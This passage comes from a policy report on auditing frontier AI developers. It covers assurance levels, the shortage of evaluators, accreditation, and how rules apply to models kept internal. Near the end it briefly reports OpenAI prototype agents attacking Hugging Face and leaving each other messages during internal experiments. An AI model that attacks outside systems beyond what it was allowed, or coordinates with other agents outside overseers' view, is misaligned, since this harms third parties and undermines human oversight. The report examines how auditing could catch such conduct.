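Under any of these rules, an audit can be a month of attacking the model or a week of reading the company's policies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly report on a particular system. This was the highest level anyone had reached when the paper came out in January 2026. At AAL-2, auditors get more private information, rely less on the company's claims, and assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

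AAL-3 and AAL-4 rely on fewer assumptions than the lower levels. At the top level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet, and the paper calls for research and trial audits to make them so.

These assurance levels describe how far readers can trust a conclusion about a company. They differ from the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, which describe what an evaluator can see of a model. An evaluator might have full white-box access to one model and still not know that the company was running a more dangerous one internally.

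METR's report on four companies seems closest to AAL-2, because METR used private information and looked beyond single models but still took some of the companies' claims on trust. An auditor at AAL-4 would need a way to verify those claims.

The levels would be useful in Illinois, where the published summaries may be short. A company listed as "substantially complied, AAL-1" has passed a much weaker check than one listed at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, so an annual audit could be out of date within a few months.

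Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo and AVERI, which could benefit from more demand for audits. Because the levels require auditors to disclose how much they took on trust, they would still be useful to a reader who distrusts the co-authors.

### Who could do the work

The Future of Life Institute's index names 12 organisations that tested flagship models before release. A rough calculation with mostly invented numbers suggests that 12 would be too few. If five developers each released four models a year, and each model needed a separate evaluation for each of the European code's four dangers, there would be 80 evaluations a year. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a team that spent 120 days a year on testing could do six. The work would need about 14 teams, and a biology team couldn't do the hacking evaluations.

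Firms that can audit paperwork are much easier to find. Accountants and security assessors have done similar work for decades, and the Illinois law's reference to accepted auditing standards suits them well. They are less likely to be able to judge the quality of a sabotage test. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything about an AI system. Chiodo is stricter, saying that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without a counterpart has nobody who can audit it.

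Firms could meet these demands by working together. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, so an accounting firm might hire SecureBio to examine the biology tests. Desai points to an existing arrangement that combines SOC 2, a standard security examination by accountants, with a certificate for AI agents that includes technical retesting every quarter.

An audit requirement could also worsen the shortage of testers. If Illinois makes every large developer find auditors with expertise in frontier safety, many will turn to the same dozen organisations. Time their specialists spend checking whether a company followed its framework is time they can't spend looking for flaws in its model.

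Brundage and colleagues think accreditation can increase the number of evaluators without lowering their quality. They propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw certificates. They model this nonprofit on the body that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. A two-person team with an endorsement in deception, for example, could then show a developer that it was competent without knowing anyone there.

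Accreditation can also keep evaluators out. The European code already calls for external evaluators to have proper security protocols and experience in conducting evaluations. A new team can't easily get experience on frontier models until a developer lets it in, and the smallest teams are least able to afford the security. Established evaluators would probably help write the requirements, and they know their own methods best, so accreditation could leave evaluators more alike as well as fewer. Financial auditing shows how small such a pool can become, since four firms audit nearly all the largest American companies.

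I think the effect of accreditation depends mainly on what the certificate entitles its holder to do. If it only makes a firm eligible for hire, developers will have fewer evaluators to choose from than they do now. If developers had to admit accredited evaluators who applied, or at least explain each refusal, the certificate would help evaluators get access they are now denied. Either way, researchers who only want to test a public model shouldn't need one.

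### Models that stay inside or go to a few customers

Several of these rules take effect when a developer releases a model, so a company might be able to avoid them by releasing less.

Licensing a model to only a few customers does not by itself exempt a developer from the European code. Under the AI Act, a developer makes a model available on the market when it supplies the model commercially for use in the Union, and the definition sets no minimum number of customers. If a signatory sold a model to only two European banks, it would still have to give an adequate number of evaluators access. The code lists limiting a model to vetted users as a possible safety measure, but a signatory that does this must still admit evaluators. A model licensed only to American firms would probably fall outside the code.

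The Illinois audit applies to the company, so it doesn't depend on how many customers a model has. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the law as requiring a framework that covers risks from the internal use of frontier models, and the auditor checks whether the company followed that framework. This gives the auditor a reason to ask about a model that nobody outside the company has seen, but it doesn't give anyone the right to test the model.

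The accord may cover more of a developer's internal work, at least on paper, because its controls apply during training as well as deployment. Those controls should stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An auditor who took this seriously would look at experiments like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Most of those agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would not have applied. Neither would the European code's duty to admit evaluators after release. The code's outside tests before release probably wouldn't have applied either, because they are part of an assessment that a developer must finish before putting a model on the market. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might have been on site when the agents began leaving each other messages, if their access covered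 training and internal tests.
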